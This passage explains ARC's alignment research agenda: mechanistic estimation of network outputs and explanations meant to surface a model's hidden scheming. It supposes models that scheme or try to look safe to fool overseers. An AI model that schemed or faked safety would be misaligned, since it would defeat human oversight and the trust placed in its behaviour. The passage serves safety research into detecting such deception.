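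ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its basic rule, which it also followed with its tiny networks, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles what we have seen. Suppose we score each number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. We check 100 numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator might start from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, then change its estimate only for the numbers it has checked. This gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

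That caution is appropriate for a model that may be trying to look safe, but it is a big change from 2019, when Christiano wanted an overseer that could learn to trust a program's beliefs from the program's success. ARC still allows this kind of inference about the outside world, such as learning from samples what people usually ask a chatbot, because nothing has optimized those questions to fool anyone.

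ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple neural networks more efficiently than sampling. The guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and ARC has only begun to think about realistic inputs.

Work on detecting when the diamond appears on camera for the wrong reason is mostly on hold. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that he didn't think anyone else at ARC could spell it out.

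*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further difficulty about what an explanation should include. An explanation of a large model has to leave out almost everything. It must still reliably include any scheming by the model, even if the scheming has no effect on training performance, while omitting countless other details that don't affect performance either. The author saw no way to achieve this. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, but didn't know whether the author would find them more comforting.

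Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its program as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior in the first place.

This second bet resembles his 2019 hope that an overseer could find a way to identify a program's beliefs about as easily as a search had found the program. He now wants gradient descent to find the explanations, as it found the networks, and he no longer requires a human overseer to be able to state them. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the research program fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
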